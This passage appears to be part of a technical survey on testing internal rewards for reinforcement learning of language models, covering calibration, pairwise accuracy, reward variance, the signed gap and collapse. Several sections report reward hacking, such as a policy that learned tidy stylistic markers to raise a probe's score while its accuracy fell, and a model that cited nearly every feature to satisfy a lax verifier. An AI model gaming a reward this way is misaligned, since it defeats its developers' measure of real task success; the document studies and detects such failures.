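| Calibration error | 0 | 0.65 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Within-prompt pairwise accuracy | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of the highest-scoring answer of eight | 50% | 78% |

The difficulty signal scores better on every pooled measure, but GRPO can learn nothing from it. The correctness signal has a Brier score worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get, but it orders every group perfectly, and its poor scale doesn't affect GRPO. Calibration is still useful for other tasks, such as deciding which questions to leave unanswered, but it should not be used to judge whether a signal is fit to be a reward.

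### The quality of the answer the reward picks

The last row of the table is a best-of-n score, the true quality of the answer with the highest reward among n:

best-of-n = (1/N) Σ_x z(x, y*_x), where y*_x is the answer to x with the highest r

Best-of-n accuracy can be compared with random and perfect selection. Random selection would match the policy's average accuracy, and perfect selection would be right whenever at least one of the n answers is. In the table these are 50% and 78%, so the correctness signal achieves all of the possible gain and the difficulty signal achieves none. For a majority-vote reward, best-of-n accuracy equals label accuracy, because the highest-scoring answer is the one that won the vote.

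Best-of-n depends only on the top-scoring answer. Suppose one correct answer scores 0.90, four wrong ones score 0.89 and three score 0.10. Best-of-n picks the correct answer, but training would also reinforce the four wrong answers that score 0.89, because they are above the group mean of 0.60. Pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal this either, because the correct answer outscores all seven wrong ones.

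*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides a public template for such a test set. It contains 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts from tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction-following. Four language models wrote the answers, and each answer is labelled correct or incorrect. A developer testing an internal reward can keep this format but should replace the answers with the policy's own.

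The benchmark also includes 16,038 human choices between two chatbot answers, and the results show why trivial baselines are worth running. On the harder prompts in this set, the baseline NaiveVerbosityModel matched the human choice 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. On the correctness labels, the baseline's average accuracy was 46%, compared with 61% for Nemotron. The same baseline is useful for testing internal rewards, since some of them favour long answers.

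### How well fixed-set scores predict training

Scoring a reward on a fixed set of answers takes much less compute than a training run, so the scores would be useful if they predicted the outcome of training. Almost all the evidence on whether they do comes from separate reward models, which stay the same while the policy changes. An internal reward changes along with the policy, so there is little reason to expect its scores to predict the outcome any better.

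In an early test, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a moderate relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies optimised against it. The researchers made ten reward models of varying quality by flipping different shares of their training labels. Each served in turn as the true reward while the other nine acted as imperfect substitutes. They measured how much of the possible gain in true reward a policy achieved with each substitute. The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method related to GRPO. Policies trained on rewards of similar accuracy could still perform very differently. Labelling more answers per prompt made accuracy a better predictor, even when the total number of labels stayed the same, which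 supports using large groups of answers in a fixed set.

Malik and colleagues found a wider gap between how well benchmark scores predict selection and how well they predict training. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25%. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of using the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. They also trained one policy with PPO on each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. An internal reward avoids that mismatch because it comes from the policy itself, but it also shares all of the policy's blind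 spots.

The difference between selection and training makes sense because best-of-n applies the reward once to answers from an unchanged policy, which is nearly what the fixed-set test does.

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. People then compared the resulting models in 12,190 blind votes. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the votes overall, and a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted them better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. Higher accuracy also did not always lead to a better model. The 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2-Reward was more accurate on the correctness labels than the 7-billion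 version (63% against 60%), but voters gave the model trained with it a lower rating (1173 against 1204). The starting model, before DPO, was rated 1178. All the training answers came from the starting model, so this experiment did not test the reward on a changing policy.

#### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. Razin and colleagues show that their spread matters too. For one prompt, the reward variance under policy π is

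Var(r) = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

where y and y′ are two independent answers from π. For a majority-vote reward this is s(1 − s), where s is the winning answer's share of the vote. It is 0.19 when two of eight agree and 0 when all eight do. The paper proves that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3), averaged over the training prompts. When the variance falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles, even if the reward orders all answers perfectly.

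They tested this on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the ground truth. One of the rewards was the ground truth itself with the differences between answers squeezed but their order intact:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
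| Reward model trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Squeezed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For roughly the first two passes over the data, one imperfect reward model even beat the ground truth. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few rewards, one of which the researchers built to have low variance. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, because the true reward levelled off earlier under the imperfect rewards and sometimes fell.

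The main experiments used a policy-gradient method that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, so it would cancel a uniform shrinking of reward differences, but it also magnifies tiny differences that may be noise. For GRPO, the number of groups with differing rewards and the reward's accuracy within those groups are therefore more informative than the raw variance.

The reward model trained on other models' answers was the most accurate of the imperfect rewards on those answers, but it worked poorly for training the policy. This suggests testing a reward on the policy's own answers, although the reward model's lower variance may also have contributed to the poor result. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the policy's own answers. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n. An internal reward will score only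 the policy's own answers in training, so there is less choice about which answers to test it on.

#### Harmful and harmless errors

Accuracy also predicts poorly because errors differ in their effect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses which outputs gain probability under policy-gradient training. An incorrect reward usually does little harm if the policy almost never produces the output, or if the reward is below the policy's average, because the output then loses probability anyway. An error can even help when a mediocre answer is much more likely than an excellent one. An accurate reward can then move the policy to the mediocre answer and keep it there for a long time, and scoring that answer too low avoids this. The harmful errors are high rewards for bad outputs, including rewards that are only moderately high if the bad output is common. The rewards for the two matching wrong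 answers in the group of eight are errors of this kind.

The paper turns this into a harm-aware accuracy. For a preferred answer y⁺, rejected answers y⁻ and the policy's average reward V̄ on the prompt, an item counts as correct if

max r(y⁻) < max{r(y⁺), V̄}

A wrong ordering is thus not penalized when every rejected answer scores below average. The study trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared these scores with the gains in true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better, but its rank correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

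Harm-aware accuracy also needs care on tasks with right and wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 0.2, a wrong one scores 0.3 and the average is 0.5, the metric does not count this as an error, even though training would make the correct answer less likely. The paper's analysis makes an exception for outputs with the highest true reward, which on these tasks include every correct answer. Ordinary pairwise accuracy is safer for such tasks.

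#### Better judges, worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, October 2026) reported a case in which less accurate judges usually trained better policies. They trained two kinds of judge to choose the better of two stories, one that reasons in writing first and one that gives only a verdict. A 32-billion-parameter judge provided the reference verdicts. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but policies trained on the verdict-only judges' preferences reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate experiment with successive checkpoints of one reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

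The reference judge is a verdict-only model from the same family as the verdict-only judges, so it may share their preferences. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the verdict-only side 42 times, which is close to chance. The experiment is good evidence that the most accurate judge need not produce the policy that the reference judge rates highest, but weak evidence that the verdict-only side's stories were better. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar mismatch in mathematics, where one answer checker was much more accurate than another but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points more.

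### A near-perfect probe that failed as a reward

A small student project shows how much a fixed-set score can differ from the result of training. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A program can check any solution exactly, and this check served as the true reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on it, then fitted a probe, a linear classifier that predicts correctness from the model's hidden state at the end of its reasoning. The probe is a borderline internal reward, like the hidden-state scorer in the first section.

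On 406 held-out problems, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.982. The average AUROC within a single problem was lower, at 0.927, which means the probe misordered about 7% of pairs within a problem, compared with about 2% of pooled pairs. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. The probe looked like an excellent reward on every measure in this section for which the project gives a figure.

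The students then trained the model for 100 steps with the probe's score as the only reward. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy according to the exact checker fell from 57% to 32%. A second run started from the model before any reinforcement learning. Its probe score also ended at 0.99, and its accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

This happened because the probe had partly learned to recognise a style. In the answers used to fit it, correct solutions tended to come with tidy, step-by-step reasoning. The students checked each answer for seven markers of this style, made up of stock phrases and numbered steps. Before training on the probe, 15% of answers had at least three markers, and the number of markers had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After the second run, all answers had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. In one typical answer, the model wrote that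 it would analyse the problem step by step and then used the number 97 twice, which the rules forbid.

The experiment used one task and a very small model, with a single training run from each starting point. The students repeated the AUROC and best-of-16 tests on a model three times as large, with similar results, but did not train it on the probe. The experiment therefore shows that the collapse can happen, but not how often it does.

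In this example, the policy's first answers contained few wrong solutions written in the style of correct ones, so the probe's mistakes on such solutions hardly affected its score. A developer can extend the fixed set by having another model rewrite wrong solutions in the style of correct ones and correct solutions in a plainer style. A large drop in pairwise accuracy after this addition would reveal the weakness before training. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose similar matched rewrites for fitting a better probe but did not try them. The test covers only the shortcuts that the developer thinks of, and a policy in training may find others.

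## Training on the reward while logging the truth

Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe did well on fixed answers but failed within 100 steps of training, so the benchmark's central test has to be a training run. The developer trains the policy on the internal reward alone, while the held-out verifier scores the same rollouts without influencing the updates. Because both scores apply to the same rollouts, a difference between them can't come from a change in the tasks or the sampling settings.

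### The training run

The procedure has five steps:

1. Evaluate the starting policy on every test split.
2. At each training step, sample a group of rollouts for each prompt and update the policy using only the internal reward.
3. Grade the same rollouts with the held-out verifier, and store both scores with the full text.
4. At fixed intervals, evaluate the policy on every split, always with the same number of answers and the same sampling settings.
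5. Continue to at least twice the number of steps intended for real use, even if accuracy has already peaked.

For the third step, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* gave the answer-key check a weight of zero in the training code. Only the training algorithm has to work without reference answers. If keys exist for only some of the training problems, grading a random sample of prompts is enough. Storing the model's responses lets the developer regrade the whole run after fixing a verifier error.

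Evaluation can take nearly as much compute as training. The splits in the mathematics and code example above contain about 1,900 problems. Sampling four answers to each produces about 7,700 rollouts, as many as 15 training steps with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt. Evaluating every 20 steps would therefore add about 75% to the compute used for sampling. Using the same random subset of each split at most checkpoints, and the full splits at every fifth checkpoint, would reduce this.

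The length of the run matters because accuracy has peaked anywhere from step 20 to step 600 in the studies described so far. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compared four training sets, with one pass over each. Training on the two largest, with 40,000 and 56,000 problems, led to clear reward hacking, while accuracy with the smaller ones was still steady or rising. But at 64 prompts per step, one pass takes about 120 steps on the smallest set and 875 on the largest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of set size from that of training length. Jin and colleagues' comparison of group sizes has a similar problem. With self-certainty as the reward, their model ended at 14.6% accuracy with eight rollouts per prompt and 9.3% with 16, but the first run stopped at step 80 and the second at step 200.

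### What to log

| Quantity | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Mean internal reward and mean true reward | Whether the two still move together |
| Reward accuracy and label accuracy | Wrong rewards, and wrong majority answers behind them |
| Within-prompt pairwise accuracy | Whether the reward still ranks right answers above wrong ones |
| Calibration error | Whether a score of 0.8 still means an 80% chance of being right |
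| Share of groups with equal internal rewards | Whether the reward still produces a gradient |
| Pass@1 and pass@k on each split | Loss of less common correct answers |
| Answer length, and share of answers cut off at the limit | Very short or padded answers |
| Repetition | Text that raises a certainty reward without adding content |
| Token entropy | How fast the policy is concentrating |
| Distinct final answers per batch | One answer spreading across different problems |

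A developer who has sampled n answers to a problem, c of them correct, can estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, without drawing new groups of k. Jin and colleagues use the standard formula

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 4 correct answers out of 32, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 70%. If training raises pass@1 while pass@k falls, the policy is concentrating on answers it already favoured.

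Some of these measurements overlap. A majority-vote reward is always 0 or 1, so calibration error has only two bins. The bin at 1 contributes the share of rollouts that are wrong but rewarded, and the bin at 0 contributes the share that are right but unrewarded. These add up to 1 minus the reward accuracy, so calibration error adds no information unless each answer is scored by its share of the vote instead. With an entropy reward, a fall in entropy shows only that the internal reward has risen, so the other measurements are needed to detect when the reward stops tracking correctness.

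Training rollouts and evaluation answers also need separate records. Developers usually sample training rollouts at temperature 1.0 and evaluation answers at about 0.6, and temperature affects both accuracy and confidence. To measure the gap on a test split, developers should compute the internal reward on the evaluation answers.

### The signed gap

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the signed gap of a policy π as

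g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

where Ĵ is the average reward used in training and J is the average true reward. A positive gap means that the training reward is too generous on average. Since a reward can be too generous before training begins, Wahi also recommends reporting g(π) − g(π₀), the change from the starting policy π₀.

Majority-vote rewards and correctness are both 0 or 1, so the developer can subtract them directly. In a group where the vote is correct, the gap is zero. In a group of G rollouts where m share a wrong winning answer and k are right, it is

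gap = (m − k)/G

whereas reward accuracy is 1 − (m + k)/G. In Shen and colleagues' example, with 18 matching wrong answers and 10 right ones among 32, the gap is 0.25 and reward accuracy is 12.5%. With 14 matching wrong answers and 13 right ones, the gap would be only 0.03, although 27 of the 32 rewards would be incorrect. The errors cancel in the gap but not in reward accuracy, so the log needs both.

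Certainty rewards and correctness have no natural common scale. In Jin and colleagues' study, average self-certainty starts at 23.8, while accuracy is a fraction between 0 and 1, so the difference between them depends mostly on the units. Even on a shared scale, a constant offset is harmless because, as Wahi points out, a reward equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks every answer correctly.

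A developer can convert a certainty reward s to a probability by fitting a logistic curve to graded answers from the starting policy:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

The fitted values of a and b stay fixed throughout training. The usual maximum-likelihood fit makes the average converted score equal to the accuracy of those answers, so the gap starts at zero. Suppose a is 0.3, accuracy starts at 15%, and self-certainty rises from 23.8 to 33 for a typical answer. The converted score rises to about 0.74. If accuracy has fallen to 12%, the gap is 0.62.

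The size of this gap is only a rough guide, because the trained policy's certainty may lie far outside the range seen in the answers used for the fit. If certainty hardly predicted correctness at the start, *a* will be close to zero and the converted score will barely move, whatever the policy does. Wahi's advice to report both average rewards as well as the gap is therefore especially important for certainty rewards.

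### Plateau, divergence and collapse

Such logs are easiest to learn to read in a setting where the true reward has no errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) builds such a setting from access-control rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which features determined any decision. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions, and the true reward was high if the explanation cited the features that determined the decision and no others. The researchers trained the model on various flawed rewards and also scored every rollout with the true reward. The flawed rewards came from programs or a judge, not from the policy itself, but the logs have the same form.

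One flawed reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to satisfy this check by citing nearly every feature. On held-out cases, the flawed reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one answer from late in training, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. Its recall was perfect but its precision was 3/8, so its F1 score, the main part of the true reward, was 0.55. The explanations cited more features without using more words, so answer length did not reveal the problem.

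Another reward checked only whether the model stated the right decision. Almost every rollout did, so the reward quickly reached 1.000, and 137 of the 150 steps had no gradient. The true reward ended at 0.714, within sampling error of where it started. A third reward, based on an outdated copy of the rules, ended more than 0.3 below the true reward in both runs. The true reward still rose to 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as in the runs trained on the exact reward (0.838 and 0.905). The outdated rules gave many answers the wrong score but mostly kept them in the right order.

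These and the earlier results suggest four patterns:

| Pattern | Internal reward | True reward | Signed gap | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Rises | Rises | Fairly stable | Rewards still differ within groups |
| Plateau | Level, often at its maximum | Level | Fairly stable | Most groups have equal rewards |
| Divergence | Rises | Falls | Widens | A property that the reward overlooks keeps growing |
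| Collapse | Near its maximum | Near zero | Near its maximum | Very low entropy, near-identical or repetitive answers |

The amount of damage is harder to predict than the pattern. With the reward that favoured citing everything, the model ended 0.22 below the average of the runs on the exact reward. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings, ten runs lost between 0.02 and 0.10. A plateau is not always safe, since in one repeat a run with almost no gradient lost as much true reward as the run with padded explanations.

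Wahi treats a rise in the training reward while the true reward falls as a sign of overoptimisation. Noise alone will often produce this pattern from one step to the next. At 20% accuracy, a batch of 64 prompts has a standard error of up to 5 points. The developer should therefore compare averages over about 20 steps, which reduces the error to about 1 point.

Even a real fall in reward accuracy can be temporary. In an experiment from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, two Qwen3 base models judged their own solutions to Countdown puzzles. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true reward kept rising. Stopping training at the first drop would have meant abandoning a reward that worked.

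### A majority-vote run on 17,000 problems

The main experiment in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* follows most of this protocol. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the roughly 17,000 problems in DAPO, once with majority-vote rewards and once with true rewards. Each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts each, so one pass through the data took about 270 steps. They tracked both rewards, along with reward accuracy and entropy, and tested the model on three sets of competition problems, generating 32 answers per problem.

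Early in training, the majority-vote model matched or slightly exceeded, on all three sets, the model trained on true rewards. Then its reward accuracy and test accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only that reward would have missed the decline. Entropy also fell faster than with true rewards.

Reward accuracy can fall without the majority answers getting worse. Suppose the majority answer is correct on 30% of prompts, and the reward is wrong for 30% of rollouts on the rest. Reward accuracy is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%. If every prompt later settles on its own majority answer, all rollouts on the other 70% of prompts earn an undeserved reward, and reward accuracy drops to 30%. Label accuracy is 30% both before and after. Only a drop in label accuracy shows that some prompts have lost a correct majority.

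The same paper varied four settings, one at a time, for five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, token entropy, length-normalised log-probability and the probability of the whole answer.

| Setting | Values tried | Majority vote | Certainty rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 to 1.2 | Best at 1.0; unstable below that | Collapse came later at 1.2, but self-certainty did better at 1.0 |
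| Prompts per update | 1 to 64 | Collapse within 20 steps at 1; most stable at 64 | The same, but little effect on self-certainty |
| KL penalty | 0 or 0.005 | Slight delay | Little effect |
| Rollouts per prompt | 4 to 32 | Collapse within 180 steps at 32 and 220 at 16; none in one pass at 4 or 8 | Sooner with 16 or more, but little effect on self-certainty |

Steps are a poor unit for some of these comparisons. With one prompt per update, each batch of 64 prompts produces 64 updates, so 20 steps can contain 1,280 updates. With all 64 prompts in one update, the same model collapsed after 280 steps, or 280 updates. The first setting fails after far fewer steps and rollouts, but not fewer updates. The log should include steps, rollouts and updates.

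The paper's plots of the sweep end after about 260 steps, but it reports collapse at roughly 1,000 steps under the most stable settings. By step 260, the tuned majority-vote and self-certainty runs had declined but not collapsed. The evidence that self-certainty also eventually collapses comes more from other work, such as the weak-supervision study, in which every self-certainty run collapsed.

### Four certainty rewards on code

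Jin and colleagues ran a similar test on programming. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on worked reasoning from a larger one, on 6,753 competition problems. The held-out measure was average accuracy over four attempts at each of 279 problems from LiveCodeBench:

| Training reward | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
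| Length-normalised log-probability | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Gap between the two most likely tokens | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |
| Unit tests | not given | 15.4% (step 100) |

With 279 problems, each figure has a standard error of up to 2 points, and each peak is the best of several noisy checkpoints. Only the decline under self-certainty is clearly larger than this noise. The other logs changed far more than accuracy did:

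| | Step 10 or earlier | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Unit tests, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Average negative log-probability per token | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

The length limit probably contributed to the early gains. The starting model's answers averaged about 7,300 tokens with a limit of 8,192, so many must have been cut off. A model that learns to write less will finish more of its answers. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the unit-test model reached 17.9% at step 80, compared with 14.7% for the best certainty-trained model. A benchmark should therefore include at least one evaluation with a limit generous enough that finishing sooner is no longer an advantage.

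Certainty rewards do not always shorten answers, according to the appendix of Jin and colleagues' paper, although the paper concludes that they consistently do. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the group size in the main experiments, three of the four rewards ended with answers of 8,000 tokens or more by steps 150 to 170, and only self-certainty ended with short answers. With 8 or 12 rollouts, the same three rewards led to answers of about 1,400 tokens or fewer. A warning rule based on length should therefore cover both increases and decreases.

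The researchers sampled eight solutions per problem at step 105 to test whether certainty still indicated correctness. After certainty training, certainty scores were higher for both correct and incorrect solutions, and the two distributions overlapped more than after training on unit tests. Their measure, the rank-biserial correlation, pools the solutions to all problems, so it has the same weakness as other pooled scores.

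They also tested whether the damage was reversible by continuing with unit-test rewards for 40 steps. From the self-certainty checkpoint at step 50, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as with unit tests from the start. From steps 80 and 105 it reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. The paper concludes that training cannot recover from late checkpoints, but this depends on the reward:

| Earlier reward | Best accuracy from step 50 | Best accuracy from step 105 |
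|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Length-normalised log-probability | 14.3% | 13.9%, then down to 12.9% |
| Gap between the two most likely tokens | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8%, still rising |

The last two nearly recovered, even though their entropy had also collapsed by step 105. Restarting from a late checkpoint is a useful optional test because it can distinguish a policy that has lost an ability from one that has only stopped showing it. Forty steps may be too few to tell in the slowest cases.

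### Model Collapse Step

If every majority-vote run eventually collapses, the time it takes might say something about the starting model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proposes this as an indicator called Model Collapse Step: the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. A model that lasts longer should gain more from ordinary training with true rewards. The paper tested this on seven models, with gains measured on AIME 2024:

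| Starting model | Model Collapse Step | Gain from true rewards (points) | Pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 | 6.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

The order of the collapse steps matches the order of the gains, apart from one tie. The rank correlation is 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. The result is promising, but it comes from seven models, five of them from the Qwen family, and one competition with 30 problems.

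The paper states that the indicator needs no ground-truth labels. But the definition of reward accuracy in its own appendix, like the one given earlier, compares each majority-vote reward with the answer key. Training the model needs no labels, but finding the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% does. (The example that follows the definition is also wrong. It treats a correct answer with a reward of zero as correctly rewarded, but the formula counts this as an error.)

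The claim would be nearly right if it said that the indicator needs few labels. If none of about 300 randomly chosen prompts, with one graded rollout each, yields a correct reward, then reward accuracy is below 1% with 95% confidence. An indicator that needs no labels may also be possible. Reward accuracy can fall below 1% only if nearly every vote is wrong, which in practice means that nearly all rollouts agree on a wrong answer. On thousands of hard problems that the model sees for the first time, near-total agreement is suspicious, and giving the same answer to many different problems is even more suspicious. But the paper did not test how well this different indicator predicts gains, and it would fail on small training sets, where nearly all rollouts can agree even when the answers are good.

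The reported saving also depends on the settings. In the paper's calculation, measuring all seven models takes 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them all with true rewards. This assumes 32 prompts per step and settings that speed up collapse. At the default 64 prompts per step, the saving would be 2.8-fold instead of 5.6-fold. With the settings used for the table, the seven runs total 1,363 steps, or about 87,000 prompts. Full training takes 119,000 prompts, so the saving would be only about a quarter.

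Model Collapse Step comes too late to be a good measure of a reward. Accuracy on the test sets starts to fall well before reward accuracy reaches 1%, so the step at which accuracy peaks on each test split is more useful. Some models also don't collapse within an ordinary run, which leaves the metric without a value. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout one pass over DAPO. The effect of model size is unclear. In the table, the larger model takes longer to collapse within both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but another appendix reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base.

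### A judge that stayed calibrated

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* shows what the log of a more reliable reward can look like. Its reward comes from a judge with about 27 billion parameters, which reads a problem and an answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept it fixed. (The abstract mentions about a hundred labels, but the training runs used 1,024.) They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 MATH problems for 100 steps, with 32 prompts and eight rollouts per step, and compared the judge's score with the answer key on all 25,600 rollouts. A second run used an ordinary judge built on the same base model:

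| Measured on the policy's own rollouts | Calibrated judge | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Signed gap during training | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Finds the only correct answer in a group of eight | 59.3% | 52.3% |

The calibrated judge's score stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as after training on the answer key (76.9%), and pass@4 rose from 85.2% to 88.4%. Average answer length increased from 837 to 1,056 tokens. This is probably a normal result of learning to solve these problems rather than padding, because the model trained on the answer key reached 1,049 tokens.

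The better-calibrated judge did not clearly produce a better policy. The ordinary judge's policy reached 75.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points. One reason is that in 57% of the groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so a judge that was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones made no difference there.

A harder training set changed the sign of the gap. The researchers selected 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed and trained for 50 steps with a reward that also gave partial credit for correct steps. On these rollouts, the judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were right, so the gap was +0.11 even though the judge and its calibration had not changed. MATH-500 accuracy still rose by 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 points for training with the answer key, and the share of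 wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%. A stable positive gap is therefore less worrying than one that widens.

This judge is a separate model rather than an internal reward. It is much larger than the policy and does not change during training. The researchers' own company built it. Each result comes from a single run on mathematics. A hundred steps is a short test, since the majority-vote run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base did not fully collapse until step 280.

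## Comparing the updates that internal and true rewards produce

Wilson and colleagues developed a test that scores the same rollouts with the internal and the true reward, computes the parameter update each would cause, and measures whether the two updates point in the same direction. The test is a compromise between a training run, which shows whether an internal reward works but can take hundreds of steps, and reward accuracy, which is quick to compute but doesn't show how the errors affect the policy.

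### Gradients and cosines

A rollout's gradient, the direction that makes the rollout more probable, is a list with one number for each of the model's billions of parameters. An update is the sum of these lists, weighted by the advantages. The cosine of two lists u and v compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = Σ_k u_k v_k / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where ‖u‖ = √(Σ_k u_k²)

For a model with two parameters, the cosine of (3, 1) and (6, 2) is 1, because they point the same way. The cosine of (3, 1) and (−1, 3) is 0, and that of (3, 1) and (−3, −1) is −1. With billions of parameters, two unrelated lists almost always have a cosine very close to 0.

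A reward affects the update only through the advantages, so a developer can store one gradient per rollout and reweight it for any reward. Wilson and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random hashing, which changed the cosine similarities by less than 0.004. They tested five models before any reinforcement learning, with 16 rollouts per mathematics problem. They kept only problems whose rollouts included both right and wrong answers, because the true reward produces no gradient on the others.

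### The split-half comparison

A cosine of 1 is too strict a standard. Most of a gradient is specific to its prompt, so even two true-reward updates from different prompts point in somewhat different directions. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the prompts at random into halves A and B and compute three cosines:

X = cos(internal-reward update on A, true-reward update on B)

Y = cos(true-reward update on A, true-reward update on B)

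Z = cos(internal-reward update on A, internal-reward update on B)

Y is the ceiling, the agreement between two independent true-reward updates. If X is about as high as Y, replacing the true reward with the internal one changes the update no more than drawing different prompts would. The final measure also corrects for the noise in both updates:

c = X / √(YZ)

To see why this works, write each half's update as its expected value m plus noise from the choice of prompts. The noise in A is unrelated to the noise in B, so it hardly affects the products in the cosines, but it makes the updates longer. If L is the length of a noisy update, and I and T stand for the internal and true rewards, then

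X ≈ m_I · m_T / (L_I L_T), Y ≈ ‖m_T‖² / L_T², Z ≈ ‖m_I‖² / L_I²

The lengths L cancel in X / √(YZ), which leaves the cosine between the two expected updates. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a majority-vote reward, X is 0.360, Y is 0.371 and Z is 0.352:

c = 0.360 / √(0.371 × 0.352) = 0.360 / 0.361 = 0.996

The results for majority voting on all five models are similar:

| Model | Ceiling Y | X | c (95% interval) |
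|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
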